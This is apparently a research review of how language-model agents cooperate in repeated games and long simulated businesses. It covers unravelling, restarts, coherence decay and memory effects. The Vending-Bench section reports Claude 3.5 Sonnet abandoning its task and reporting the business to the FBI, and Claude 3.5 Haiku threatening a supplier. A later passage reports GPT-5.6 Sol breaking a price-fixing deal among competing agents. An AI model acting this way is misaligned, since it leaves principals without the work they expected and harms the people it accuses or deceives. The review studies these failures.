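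GPT-4o mini cooperated most in the shortest games, where it had the least to gain from cooperating. This pattern could occur without the model reasoning backwards from the end of the game. If a model always opens with cooperation and sometimes retaliates later, its average cooperation rate will be higher in shorter games because fewer of its choices come after a defection. GPT-4o mini's play gives no sign that the stated chance of the game ending lowered its cooperation.

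Since the chance of another round stays the same throughout such a game, the experiment can't show whether Gemini 2.5 Flash counts down to a known end. It shows only that the model distinguishes a game that is likely to continue from one that will probably stop at once. The model might have compared the value of cooperating and defecting, or it might have treated a game with a 25 per cent chance of another round as almost a single-round game and followed the standard advice to defect. Chances just above and just below 50 per cent would be a harder test than 25 and 90 per cent.

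### What the models' explanations add

Affonso found that when the Gemini 3 models explained their choices, they often used the words "trust" and "reputation" through round nine, then switched to "strategic" and "defect" in round ten. This supports the view that they treated the last round differently. But it doesn't show whether they reasoned about how many rounds remained or followed a rule to defect in the last round, because a model following that rule would also write about defecting in round ten.

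Payne and Alloui-Cros collected almost 32,000 explanations that language models gave for their moves, and had two models check a random tenth of them for references to the remaining rounds or the chance of the game ending. They conclude that reasoning about the game's length and the opponent influenced the players' choices. In one game with a 25 per cent chance of ending, Gemini justified a defection by saying that the game might stop soon and that the opponent had defected twice in three rounds. Either reason could have been enough, and the explanation doesn't show which of them mattered.

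The arithmetic in an explanation may also not match the choice. In the mistaken explanation mentioned earlier, Gemini's estimate was four rounds, which is the average when the chance of ending is 25 per cent. The same model usually cooperated under that condition. If it defected in that game, as it almost always did when the chance was 75 per cent, its mistaken estimate was probably not the reason.

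In separate calls, Huynh and colleagues asked the models which of two plans for the whole game had the higher average payoff: paying 2 units every round and reaching the target, or paying nothing and missing it. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.6 Luna mostly answered correctly, and their answers changed with the risk, but their contributions hardly changed. So a model can be able to do a calculation without using it to choose. This needn't be a contradiction, because a very cautious player could give the right answer about averages and still prefer the safe plan.

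Choices are therefore better evidence than explanations, especially in games where calculation and habit lead to different moves. GPT-5.6 Luna's last payments are the clearest sign of computation in these experiments, and Qwen3-235B's are the clearest sign of a last-round rule. Gemini 2.5 Flash responded to the chance that the game would end, but perhaps only roughly. Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-4.1 certainly responded to the last round, but we can't tell from a prisoner's dilemma whether they calculated. Claude Opus 4.6's late averages show neither computation nor a rule, and Qwen 2.5 responded at most to the type of game.

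Teo suggests that the sudden drops in Affonso's data reflect an ability that appears only in models larger than those Teo tested. That could be true of Gemini 3 Pro, but a last-round drop does not by itself show better reasoning. Qwen3-235B, which has about seven times as many parameters as Teo's largest model, stops cooperating in the last round even when the payment it saves is worth a tenth of what it puts at risk.

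## Do language models learn across games or recover after a restart?

The students in Selten and Stoecker's experiment played a dozen games before they began to defect earlier in the game. A language-model agent's weights stay fixed, so a finished game can change how the agent plays later only if the experimenter gives it some record of that game, in the prompt or in notes it can read.

In many experiments, language models carry nothing over from one game to the next. In *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026), each model plays 20 separate games under each condition. The prompt starts afresh every time, so the model can learn only from earlier rounds of the same game. Any trend across the 20 games is therefore due to chance, and a late drop in cooperation can't come from unravelling over successive games.

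### Passing on a record of earlier games

In *SODE*, Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026) did let agents carry experience from one match to the next. They grouped five agents, all running on the same model, and had every pair play a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The prompt included the number of rounds. All ten pairs then played further sets of matches. After the first set, each agent's prompt also described the earlier matches without identifying the partners, so an agent could learn how partners tend to behave but couldn't recognise any of them.

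Jung and colleagues describe this record as totals of past choices, but the prompt they print lists each match round by round. This matters for unravelling because an agent can learn from the list, but not from totals, that partners tend to defect in round nine.

In some groups, two or all five of the agents had instructions to act as "resilient cooperators", like the people who stabilised cooperation in Mao and colleagues' month of games. These agents were told to cooperate by default, punish a defection only briefly and not exploit the last rounds. The other agents, called ordinary agents here, received no such instructions.

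As in the human studies, the measure of unravelling was the round in which a player first defected, set at 11 for a player who never defected. But some agents defected early or switched back and forth, rather than cooperating up to some point and then stopping, which made unravelling hard to see. Embrey and colleagues had the same difficulty with human beginners.

The table shows how behaviour differed between groups. Cooperation is in percentage points and first defection in rounds, with a minus sign meaning earlier.

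| Model | Ordinary agents' cooperation, two resilient cooperators instead of none | Ordinary agents' first defection, same comparison | Resilient cooperators' cooperation, two in the group instead of five | Resilient cooperators' first defection, same comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +14.2 | +1.3 | −3.5 | −1.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | +11.8 | +0.5 | −19.0 | −3.4 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | +0.9 | 0.0 | −12.1 | −3.0 |
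| Llama-3.1-8B | −11.5 | 0.0 | −5.7 | −1.8 |
| Gemma 3 12B | −8.9 | −2.9 | −23.5 | −6.5 |

The Qwen, DeepSeek and Olmo models are reasoning models, trained to work through a problem in writing before they answer. Jung and colleagues conclude that resilient cooperators improve the play of ordinary agents only among reasoning models, although Olmo's play barely changed.

The improvement may not involve learning across games. An ordinary agent in the mixed group played half its matches against a resilient cooperator. If it returned cooperation within each match, it would cooperate more from the first set. Learning would make the gap grow from one set to the next, but an average over all the sets can't show that growth.

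Gemma's resilient cooperators did not cooperate for long with ordinary agents, who made up three of their four partners in the mixed group. If the resilient cooperators treated each other as they did in the all-resilient group, then their first defection, which came 6.5 rounds earlier on average, came about 8.6 rounds earlier in matches with ordinary agents. Since the first defection can't be later than 11 on this measure, they must have first defected in those matches by round 2.4 on average. That is far too early for an end-game effect, and they were more likely retaliating against partners who defected at the start.

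All five models are small, with between 7 and 12 billion parameters. Larger models may make better use of a record of earlier games.

### A reminder about the total score

Jung and colleagues also found defection unrelated to experience or the approaching end of the game. In round three of a 30-round game, Qwen3-8B calculated that if its partner cooperated with probability *p*, cooperating would earn 3*p* on average and defecting would earn 5*p* + (1 − *p*), or 4*p* + 1, which is always more. This is correct for a single round, but it ignores how the partner will react in the remaining 27.

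To see whether the model could take those rounds into account, they added a sentence saying that the best choice for one round may not give the highest total score. They tested this on Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B in 30-round games against two kinds of program. Generous programs start by cooperating and always cooperate after the agent cooperates. Extortionate programs start by defecting, always defect after the agent defects, and sometimes defect after it cooperates.

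Qwen3-8B cooperated more with the generous programs than with the extortionate ones, by 53 percentage points without the reminder and 80 with it. Llama cooperated slightly less with the generous programs than with the extortionate ones, with or without the reminder. In the five-agent groups with two resilient cooperators, the reminder also led Qwen3-8B to cooperate more and defect later, while its effect on Llama was weaker and less consistent.

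But the reminder doesn't seem to have made Qwen3-8B better at maximising its total. An agent that always cooperates with the harsher extortionate program earns about 55 points on average over 30 rounds, according to the program's published probabilities, while an agent that always defects earns 30. Qwen3-8B's cooperation with extortionate programs collapsed quickly with or without the reminder. The reminder apparently made it more likely to reward a good partner. It may not have had enough experience of the extortionate programs to learn that cooperating with them earned more points.

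### Passing on lessons

In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, Madmoun and Lahlou (2025) gave models advice drawn from earlier games instead of a record of those games. Four open models, including Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3, played a two-player prisoner's dilemma, a four-player version and a public goods game, each for three rounds. After each game, Claude Opus 4.1 read the logs and wrote a strategic lesson for the players' next prompts. The models then played a ten-round public goods game in which they could pay to punish one another.

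Players with these lessons earned an average of 153.6 tokens in the final game, while players with no earlier games earned 211.7. Players whose lessons were empty advice, such as "Consider your options carefully", earned 251.1. One DeepSeek agent said it would defect from round one because mutual defection had dominated the earlier games. Among humans, unravelling takes many games to reach the early rounds, but here a lesson from three-round games immediately affected the first round of a ten-round game.

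So text can carry experience from one game to another, but a summary may leave out the conditions under which the lesson was true. Payoffs measure this only indirectly, because punishment lowers them too, and Madmoun and Lahlou report 0 per cent cooperation with both kinds of lesson. The comparison is also noisy, since players with empty advice earned 19 per cent more than players with no advice, even though they knew no more about the earlier games if the lessons were all that carried over.

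### Following the last outcome

A model with a full record may still not learn from it as a person would. In *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, Horowitz and Plonsky (2025) had 110 people and two older models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, choose between two options 100 times, and showed them the outcomes of both options after each choice. In one task, option A always gave nothing, while option B gave 1 point nine times out of ten and otherwise lost 10.

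The models mostly chose whichever option had just done better. They did so in 78 to 91 per cent of their choices, depending on the model and the format of its history, compared with 67 per cent of people's choices. Listing the whole history in every prompt didn't stop this, although it helped Gemini in a task where one option was never worse than the other.

People also tended to switch after a surprise, even when the surprise favoured their previous choice. Those who had just avoided option B's rare loss moved to B 58 per cent of the time, compared with 48 per cent when B had produced its ordinary gain. The models showed no such tendency.

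These were individual choices with unknown payoffs and no partner, so the results may not carry over to cooperation. In a prisoner's dilemma, defecting would have earned more in every past round, whatever the partner did. An agent that chose whichever action would have earned more in the last round would therefore defect from round two onwards, so cooperation would drop early rather than late. A short memory doesn't rule out unravelling either, because Selten and Stoecker's learning rule uses only the latest game. But the player has to remember the round in which they planned to defect, and an agent can do that only if its record shows the planned round.

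### Three meanings of a restart

An experimenter can restart a language-model agent in at least three ways. In an announced restart, the experimenter keeps the old record in the prompt and tells the agent that more rounds will follow. In a context clear, the experimenter deletes the whole record, so the agent starts a new game with no memory of the old one. In a silent rollback, the experimenter deletes only the most recent part of the record and lets the agent continue from there without telling it about the deletion.

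Only the announced restart matches Andreoni's experiment, in which people started giving again while remembering the earlier rounds. We know of no experiment that has given language-model agents a surprise restart like this.

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing whether language models learn across games or recover after a restart, in *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents*. Ten agents played a public goods game for ten rounds, in some groups alongside one or two programs that always contributed everything. Without these programs, contributions typically started at around 55 per cent of an agent's wealth and fell by about 3 percentage points a round. The agents then played a single round with "9 new strangers", keeping only a summary of their beliefs.

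In that round, GPT-4.1 gave very little, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lot, and DeepSeek-V3 gave about 4.1 of its 10 tokens, or 41 per cent. DeepSeek-V3 may have recovered, since a fall of 3 percentage points a round would have left contributions near 27 per cent by round ten. But the partners, the length of the game, the stakes and the agent's memory all changed at once. GPT-4.1's small contribution is consistent with an agent that gives only to encourage later giving, since there was no later round, but it is equally consistent with an agent that gives little to strangers.

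*Preventing Rogue Agents Improves Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Barbi, Yoran and Geva, 2025) used a silent rollback in a simulated fishery. The agents catch fish from a shared stock and discuss their plans, and then the remaining fish double in number, up to a limit. A monitor used the uncertainty in an agent's output to estimate how likely the group was to fail. When the estimated risk was high enough, the program deleted the last discussion and the agents held it again, unaware of the first attempt. The rollback did not return the fish already caught to the stock.

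With at most one rollback per game, the share of Qwen-1.5-110B groups whose fishery survived all 12 rounds rose from 35 to 55 per cent, a difference of four games in 20 with widely overlapping margins of error. The fishery always survived in GPT-4o's groups, but the efficiency of their fishing rose from 69 to 76 per cent. Neither measure shows whether cooperation fell before the rollback and recovered after it. A second discussion may also go better by chance, since the monitor selects discussions for rollback when they seem to be going badly.

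Barbi and colleagues' other game, a detective game played by Llama-3.1-70B, gives a better idea of what a reset can repair. They read 50 cases that had set off the monitor. An agent had passed on false information in 48 per cent of them, kept asking about the same suspect in 16 per cent, and lost track of its role in 8 per cent. Deleting such messages could help a confused agent, but it wouldn't change how many rounds a strategic agent has left.

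### What each explanation predicts

Suppose an agent plays a ten-round prisoner's dilemma against a tit-for-tat program, cooperates for nine rounds and defects in the tenth. The experimenter then announces ten more rounds and keeps the record in the prompt. The program will defect in round eleven, because it copies the agent's last move. An agent that cooperates anyway, continues until round 19 and defects in round 20 earns

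$$0 + 8 \times 3 + 5 = 29$$

points, while one that keeps defecting earns 10. With two extra rounds the best totals are 5 and 2, and with one they are 0 and 1. An agent that has recognised the program and computes from the horizon should therefore cooperate again if the experimenter adds at least two rounds, but not if there is only one. A last-round rule could produce the same pattern, because a single extra round is also a last round.

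If cooperation fell earlier because of retaliation, announcing a restart shouldn't raise it, because the partner's defections are still in the agent's history. An agent that attends mainly to the latest round is an exception and may forgive as soon as its partner cooperates again. If the agent has lost track of the task, its cooperation should also stay low, because it now has an even longer text to follow.

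Clearing the context can't show why cooperation dropped, because the agent then plays a first game again and cooperation returns to its starting level whatever the cause. The test can distinguish the explanations if the experimenter deletes the record of earlier rounds but still tells the agent that this is round ten of ten. The agent should then keep defecting if the drop was end-game play, but cooperate again if it was retaliation or deterioration.

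After a silent rollback to round seven, the agent sees exactly the text it saw the first time. Its chance of cooperating in that round must therefore be unchanged, so any evidence has to come from later rounds.

| Cause of the late drop | Announced restart, record kept | Context cleared, new game | Silent rollback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy | Rise if enough rounds are added | Rise | Earlier level, then a drop in the same rounds |
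| Retaliation | Little or no rise while the defections still count | Rise | Earlier level, then a drop if the partner defects again |
| Decay | No rise, unless the announcement refocuses the agent | Rise | Earlier level, then a drop if the text grows too long again or the mistake recurs |

These tests need a model whose cooperation falls, which rules out agents like Teo's, whose contributions stayed almost flat. An announcement may also remind a confused agent of the task, so the experimenter should repeat the rules to some agents without adding any rounds.

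## What does a deteriorating agent do to cooperation in a long run?

Researchers have mostly studied coherence decay in simulated businesses, which run for far longer than a ten-round game. Few of these simulations test cooperation directly, but they show the mistakes an agent makes when it loses track of its task, some of which would look like defection.

### Breakdowns in a vending-machine business

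*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gave each agent $500 and a vending machine that cost $2 a day to run. The agent had to order goods by email, restock the machine, set prices and collect the money. It could see only the last 30,000 tokens of its history but could keep notes in several databases. Each model had five runs of up to 2,000 messages.

Breakdowns usually began with a small mistake. A supplier gave a delivery date, and the agent tried and failed to restock that morning, before the goods had arrived. A person could have waited a few hours, but the agents often treated the failure as a crisis.

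In its shortest run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet also wrongly assumed that the business would fail after ten days without sales, when the real condition was ten days without paying the fee. It declared the business closed, reported the continuing $2 charge to the FBI as a crime, and refused to go on, although it still had $476. Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its stock once, too early, and accused the supplier of keeping its money. It then threatened legal action, with deadlines that shrank from 30 days to one second.

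This table takes examples from *Vending-Bench* and suggests what the same failures could do in a prisoner's dilemma.

| Failure | Example | Possible effect on cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong belief about the state | Haiku thought that the supplier had cheated it | The agent punishes a partner who cooperated |
| Forgotten commitment | Agents forgot orders they had placed | The agent breaks an agreement it no longer remembers |
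| Loop | o3-mini spent long periods only waiting for the next day | The agent repeats one action, whatever the partner does |
| Invalid move | o3-mini wrote out its commands as ordinary text for about 1,300 messages | Depends on how the program scores an unreadable answer |
| Changed goal | Sonnet looked for permits for a new location instead of restocking | The agent stops trying to earn points |

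Not all of these failures lower cooperation. An agent stuck in a loop of cooperating would look unusually forgiving. Invalid moves can push the measured rate either way. In the shared-pool game described below, one prompting method lost 48 per cent of its decisions in groups of 100 agents because the answers were too long or unreadable. When the program couldn't read an answer, it made the agent wait, so the agent took nothing from the pool and looked restrained.

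Haiku's threats resemble retaliation, but the supplier had sent the goods. An experimenter can distinguish such threats from real retaliation by checking the agent's complaint against the record. Agents may also react to real defections, and the Memory Curse study examines whether a record of these is enough to lower cooperation.

An agent may also break an agreement deliberately. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a newer test in which three models ran competing vending machines and could email one another. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Forgetting is a less likely explanation here because the agent broke its own proposal so quickly and could gain customers by doing so, but one would have to read its reasoning to confirm this.

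### Did the agents run out of memory?

Backlund and Petersson compared the average day each model stopped selling with the average day its 30,000-token memory filled up. The correlation across nine models was only 0.167, so they concluded that the growing length of the text couldn't be the sole cause of the breakdowns.

That correlation depends heavily on one model, Gemini 2.0 Pro, which stopped selling on day 25 but didn't fill its memory until day 111. Among the other eight models, the correlation is 0.81. This doesn't show that a full memory causes breakdowns, since both dates also depend on how much a model does each day, but the low correlation across all nine models is weak evidence against a link.

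Other results are more convincing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept selling for an average of 51 days after its memory had filled, so its breakdowns came after the visible text had stopped growing. Losing the oldest messages could still have caused them. But GPT-4o mini performed worse with a larger memory, which is the opposite of what we would expect if forgetting were the main problem.

### Current models

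Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best average in the original test, at $2,218. The top models on Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* now do much better, but the tests are not directly comparable because the new version lasts a simulated year and, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page, adds complications such as adversarial suppliers. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led with an average of $15,515 over five runs, followed by Claude Opus 5 with $11,182. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), GPT-6 Sol averaged $14,428, Grok 4.7 $10,537 and Claude Opus 5.5 $9,235.

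GPT-6 Astra's score has a margin of plus or minus $1,074. If one of its five runs had ended with nothing, that margin would have more than doubled, whether it is a standard deviation or a standard error. So none of the runs seems to have broken down completely, as runs of every model did in 2025, although there could have been smaller lapses that don't show in the average.

In *MerchantBench*, Shi, Tao and colleagues (2026) found more signs of deterioration. They had eight models run an online shop for 365 simulated days. Each model did this three times with each of two agent frameworks, the programs that connect a model to its tools. ReAct is a simple loop, while Hermes adds functions for memory, planning and running code. The best combination, Qwen3.7-Max with Hermes, finished with 27.3 per cent of the average assets of three people who had never run an online shop. Six of the 16 combinations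 did worse than a simple program with fixed rules.

Some agents gradually became less active. With ReAct, Qwen3.7-Max acted in 68 per cent of its scheduled decision periods in the first quarter of the year and 23 per cent in the last. In one run, Kimi K2.6 decided on day 104 that its shop couldn't recover, and then did nothing in 355 of the remaining 523 periods. The human players stayed active throughout.

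But deterioration doesn't explain the whole gap between people and models, because an agent can stay on task for a year and still be bad at the business. With ReAct, GPT-5.6 Sol acted in at least 99.4 per cent of its decision periods in every 30-day stretch, and its runs ended with similar amounts, yet it earned only 19 per cent of the human average.

The same caution applies to bankruptcies. In *CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026), agents ran a simulated start-up for 500 days, and most leading models struggled to avoid bankruptcy even in their best run. This difficulty could come from deterioration or from poor early decisions. *RetailBench* (2026) identifies the lack of a consistent long-term policy as one of three recurring failures, along with incomplete evidence gathering and superficial decisions.

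Performance doesn't always fall in a long run. In *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), where a program manages the agent's context and provides a lasting memory, the strongest model, Qwen3.8-Max-Preview, improved over a simulated year. An experimenter therefore can't assume that a current model has deteriorated just because the run was long.

### Emptying a shared pool

In a long run of GovSim, a game about a shared resource, an error can produce the same outcome as end-game play. Five agents share a pool of up to 100 units. In each round, every agent privately decides how much to take. What remains then doubles, up to the 100-unit limit, and the pool collapses if it falls below 5.

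If the pool starts full at 100 units, the agents can take 50 units every round (10 each), because the remaining 50 grow back to 100. If they divide the whole pool instead, each takes 20 and nothing is left to grow back.

In the last round, taking everything is the best choice for the group. Over 120 rounds, a group that takes 50 units a round and empties the pool at the end collects

$$119 \times 50 + 100 = 6{,}050$$

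units. If it empties the pool in round 12, it collects 11 × 50 + 100 = 650.

Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, ran the game for 120 rounds, ten times its usual length. They presented it as three stories, about a lake of fish, a public pasture and a polluted river, all with the same arithmetic. All the agents used the same model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, and couldn't communicate. The prompt told them to work out a division of labour from the situation they all saw.

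In the fishing version, the agents kept the pool full until the end of the game and then emptied it. But half of the pasture games had collapsed by round 12, and half of the river games by round 28. The agents in these games had been taking almost exactly half of the pool each round before they took nearly all of it in a single round.

The agents had no end-game reason to do this, since at least 92 rounds were left. The calculations they wrote before choosing show what went wrong. In ordinary rounds, they divided the sustainable half of the pool by the number of agents. In the collapse round, they divided the whole pool instead. With a full pool, that means 100 ÷ 5 instead of 50 ÷ 5.

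The same division would be correct in round 120, so the error is visible only when the calculation is read alongside the round number. The calculation is also evidence against deliberate exploitation, because an agent that wanted to profit at the others' expense would take more than an equal share, and these agents took equal shares of the wrong total. Written explanations can be misleading, as the earlier prisoner's dilemmas showed, but here the calculation matches the amount the agents took.

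The next table shows what happens to a full pool when some agents take 20 units and the rest take 10.

| Agents dividing the whole pool | Total taken | Left | Next round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| 1 | 60 | 40 | 80 |
| 4 | 90 | 10 | 20 |
| 5 | 100 | 0 | Collapsed |

A full pool can survive this mistake by up to four agents, but it collapses at once if all five make it in the same round. Roughly 5.6 per cent of rounds in the pasture games ended in collapse. If the agents had made the mistake independently, each would have needed to make it about 56 per cent of the time to produce that rate, and their ordinary harvests would have been far above half the pool. They were not, so the mistakes must have been linked, probably because the agents shared the same model and saw nearly the same text. Copies of one model can therefore appear to have agreed to defect when they have only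 made the same error.

### Five worlds over fifteen days

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) studied social behaviour over a longer period by placing agents in a simulated town for 15 days of real time. The agents had lasting memories and more than 120 tools, and could vote on rules, share out resources and delete one another. Four worlds each used a single model (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5-mini), and a fifth mixed the models.

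All the worlds began with the same roles and rules, but the outcomes ranged from stable government by discussion and voting to the collapse of the whole population. Differences were visible within the first week. Akkil and colleagues also found that agents using the same model behaved differently in the mixed world than among copies of themselves.

With only one world per condition, we can't tell how much of the difference came from the models and how much from chance. A second world of Claude agents might have ended differently. Runs of the same model varied widely in *Vending-Bench*, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet's worst run finished with $476 and its other four averaged about $2,650.

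The study shows that the same starting rules can lead to such different outcomes, but it is much weaker evidence that the agents deteriorated. A population might collapse because its members managed resources badly, fought one another or lost track of what they were doing. The agents also used live weather reports, news and the internet, and Akkil and colleagues acknowledge that this makes it hard to trace long-term behaviour to any one internal cause. Repeating each world several times would separate the effect of the model from chance, but detecting deterioration would also require testing what the agents still remembered and understood.

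The *Agent Drift* paper appears to offer more precise figures for how agents decline over time, though they come from a simulation model rather than from observed agents. The figures can illustrate what would happen if agents drifted at certain rates, but they aren't evidence of whether real agents drift at those rates.

### What sets deterioration apart

Breakdowns should be scattered over time, because different runs go wrong at different points. Suppose the pasture groups had the same chance of collapsing in every round. For half of them to collapse by round 12, that chance must be

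$$1 - 0.5^{1/12} \approx 0.056,$$

or 5.6 per cent. The same calculation gives about 2.4 per cent for the river groups. These rates come from the 120-round games, but they also roughly fit the ordinary 12-round games. They predict that pasture groups would survive for 74 per cent of a 12-round game on average, and river groups for 88 per cent. Yuan and colleagues observed 72 and 84.5 per cent. Making the game ten times longer doesn't seem to have delayed the collapses, as it should have if the agents had been reacting to the approaching end.

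Even if the chance of error is constant and no agent is getting worse, the share of surviving groups falls from round to round. To show coherence decay, an experimenter must find that errors become more common among the groups still playing. Yuan and colleagues give no error rate by round, so we can't tell whether the length of the run caused the mistakes behind their early collapses.

A deteriorating agent's results should also vary widely between runs with the same model, instructions and partners. In *MerchantBench*, the standard deviation of Qwen3.7-Max's final assets with Hermes was 55 per cent of their average. But high variance alone doesn't establish deterioration. Normann and Wallace's human pairs also ranged from almost no cooperation to complete cooperation, and small differences in early choices can lead two sound agents to different results. The case for deterioration is stronger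 if the agent also fails at tasks unrelated to cooperation. When o3-mini stopped using the correct format for commands, it couldn't use any of its tools, including the one for moving to the next day. An agent that defects strategically should still be able to follow the format and report the state of the game, and later tests can use this difference.

A deteriorating agent should respond little to changes in the payoffs. The GovSim results support this indirectly. Its three stories were worded differently but had identical payoffs, yet groups survived for 99 per cent of a 12-round game in the fishing version and only 72 per cent in the pasture version. Backlund and Petersson tested an incentive more directly by removing GPT-4o mini's $2 daily fee. Sales didn't rise, and the model often got stuck waiting for the next day. But removing the fee also made waiting free, so the idleness could partly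 have been a response to the change.

The announced end also should not matter to an agent that has lost track of it. A partial failure can be more confusing, because the agent may remember the wrong end and respond to that. On day 282 of a *MerchantBench* run, Qwen3.7-Max wrongly recalled day 285 as the last day. It stopped filling empty places in its shop, although 83 days remained, and corrected itself only after day 285 had passed. In a cooperation game, the same error could cause an ordinary end-game drop in the wrong round, followed by a recovery when the game continued.

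## Can a record of past defections lower cooperation by itself?

An agent that understands the task and has no reason to think about the end may still stop cooperating because its record contains defections by others. To test whether this record is enough, an experimenter has to vary how much of the past the agent sees while keeping the rules, payoffs and expected length of the game the same. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) did this with seven open models in *The Memory Curse*.

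### Longer histories, less cooperation

Copies of the same model played one another in four games. Before each choice, they saw the rules, the round number and the results of the last 0 to 80 rounds, depending on the history length being tested, and then wrote out their reasoning. The prompt gave a 99 per cent chance of another round and instructed the agents to maximise their long-run total. Each combination of model, game and history length had three runs of up to 500 rounds.

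In the prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators earned 200 points each, two defectors earned 100 each, and a lone defector earned 300. In the public goods game, three players each kept or contributed one point. In the trust game, two cooperators earned 10 points each, two defectors earned 4 each, and a player who defected on a cooperator could earn 20. In the traveller's dilemma, two players each claimed 2, 3, 4 or 5 points, and only a claim of 5 counted as cooperation. Both received the lower claim, but if the claims differed, the lower claimant gained 2 points and the other lost 2.

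An ordinary end-game effect can't explain the results, because an agent with a 99 per cent chance of another round can always expect 99 more. An agent might still guess from the round number that the game will stop soon, as some people seem to do. But the round numbers and the stated chance of another round were the same however much history agents saw, so neither can explain why agents who saw more of it cooperated less.

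The table shows cooperation rates, in per cent, for some of the 28 combinations of model and game.

| Model and game | No history | 1 round | 2 rounds | 5 rounds | 20 rounds | 80 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, prisoner's dilemma | 47.4 | 99.1 | 92.1 | 36.2 | 16.7 | 20.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, prisoner's dilemma | 36.0 | 100 | 100 | 99.9 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, public goods | 0.0 | 72.5 | 75.4 | 50.4 | 13.1 | 4.0 |
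| Llama-3.3-70B, trust game | 0.2 | 100 | 50.8 | 47.0 | 45.7 | 6.9 |
| Gemma-3-12B, trust game | 1.4 | 0.1 | 51.2 | 44.9 | 20.4 | 9.5 |
| Mistral-7B, trust game | 14.5 | 21.8 | 37.8 | 40.2 | 37.6 | 34.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, trust game | 5.3 | 100 | 98.0 | 92.0 | 99.2 | 98.3 |

Liu and colleagues classify 18 of the 28 combinations as showing the "memory curse". In all 18, agents cooperated less with 80 visible rounds than with two, and in 15 the drop was more than 20 percentage points. The other three all involve Mistral-7B, whose cooperation in the trust game fell by only 3 points.

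In the remaining ten combinations, including five of the seven models in the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation was at least 97 per cent with 80 visible rounds. Their prompts contained just as many past rounds but almost no defections, so a long record is not enough to make an agent defect.

When agents see a longer history, each defection can lower cooperation for more rounds. Suppose a partner defects by accident in 1 per cent of rounds. A two-round history then contains a defection about 2 per cent of the time, and an 80-round history about 55 per cent of the time. An agent that defects whenever it sees a past defection will therefore defect far more often with the longer history. If its partner follows the same rule, each retaliation adds another defection to the record, and the pair may never return to cooperating.

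These cooperation rates are averages over whole runs, but the payoffs suggest that cooperation also fell within some runs. For GPT-OSS-20B in the prisoner's dilemma with 80 visible rounds, the average payoff was 114 points a round with all rounds weighted equally and 134 with early rounds weighted more. If the runs lasted all 500 rounds, this implies roughly 152 points a round over the first 100 rounds and 104 after that, close to the 100 that two permanent defectors would earn. An experimenter who stopped soon after this early fall might have called it a late drop. Not every affected combination followed this pattern, since Gemma-3-12B's payoffs in the traveller's dilemma were higher later in the run.

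### Replacing the record

A longer history changes both the length of the prompt and the information it contains about the partner. To separate these effects, Liu and colleagues kept the history at 80 rounds in the trust game but replaced all but the most recent rounds with invented ones in which both players cooperated. The last row of this table gives the results for an ordinary two-round history.

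| Visible history | Gemma-3-12B | GPT-OSS-20B | Llama-3.3-70B | Llama-4-Scout | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 real rounds | 9.5 | 3.4 | 6.9 | 2.2 | 34.8 |
| 40 invented, 40 real | 10.6 | 13.5 | 31.6 | 11.6 | 28.5 |
| 60 invented, 20 real | 24.8 | 18.4 | 53.8 | 45.6 | 29.8 |
| 70 invented, 10 real | 46.0 | 26.4 | 65.8 | 70.8 | 32.7 |
| 78 invented, 2 real | 84.0 | 36.3 | 97.4 | 87.9 | 45.4 |
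| 2 real rounds only | 51.2 | 28.7 | 50.8 | 45.0 | 37.8 |

With 78 invented rounds, every model cooperated more than it did with 80 real ones, and three of the five cooperated in at least 84 per cent of their choices. The two histories were about as long, so the content must have caused the recovery. If a long prompt had made the models lose track of the game, the invented rounds should not have helped.

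But the experiment doesn't show that the agents had been overreacting, because changing the record also changed what they ought to believe about their partner. It is probably sensible to trust a partner who has cooperated in 78 of the last 80 rounds, even after two defections, but not one who has defected in most of them.

Besides removing old defections, the invented rounds raised cooperation themselves. All five models cooperated more with 78 invented rounds and two real ones than with two real rounds alone. For Llama-3.3-70B the difference was 47 points. Filling the 78 lines with results from an unrelated game would be a more neutral test, because the agent would learn nothing about its partner from them. It would also show whether real defections lower cooperation more when the record is longer, which this experiment can't rule out.

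A second version of the test, in the traveller's dilemma, comes closer to isolating the effect of defections. The invented rounds showed either only joint cooperation or a mix of joint cooperation and joint defection, based on how often the agents had made high and low claims. With two real rounds, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 41.8 per cent of the time after the purely cooperative record and 3.1 per cent after the mixed one. Mistral-7B's rate fell from 52.4 to 28.8 per cent, while the two Llama models almost always cooperated after either record. For some models, recorded defections lower cooperation even when the record's length is unchanged.

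### Partners with unequal memories

Liu and colleagues also paired an agent that saw two past rounds with a copy of the same model that saw 80. In the trust game, Gemma-3-12B cooperated 38.0 per cent of the time with the short history and 17.7 per cent with the long one. The long-history agent cooperated less in all five models tested, by 10 to 28 percentage points. Its partner was the more cooperative of the two, so the partner's current behaviour can't explain the difference. However, the two roles in this game have different payoffs and the short-history agent was always Player 1, so the roles might account for part of the gap.

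The public goods game avoids this problem because all three players have the same payoffs. When one short-history copy of GPT-OSS-20B played with two long-history copies, the short-history copy contributed 37.7 per cent of the time and the long-history copies contributed 5.0 per cent of the time. For Mistral-7B, the figures were 70.6 and 48.8 per cent.

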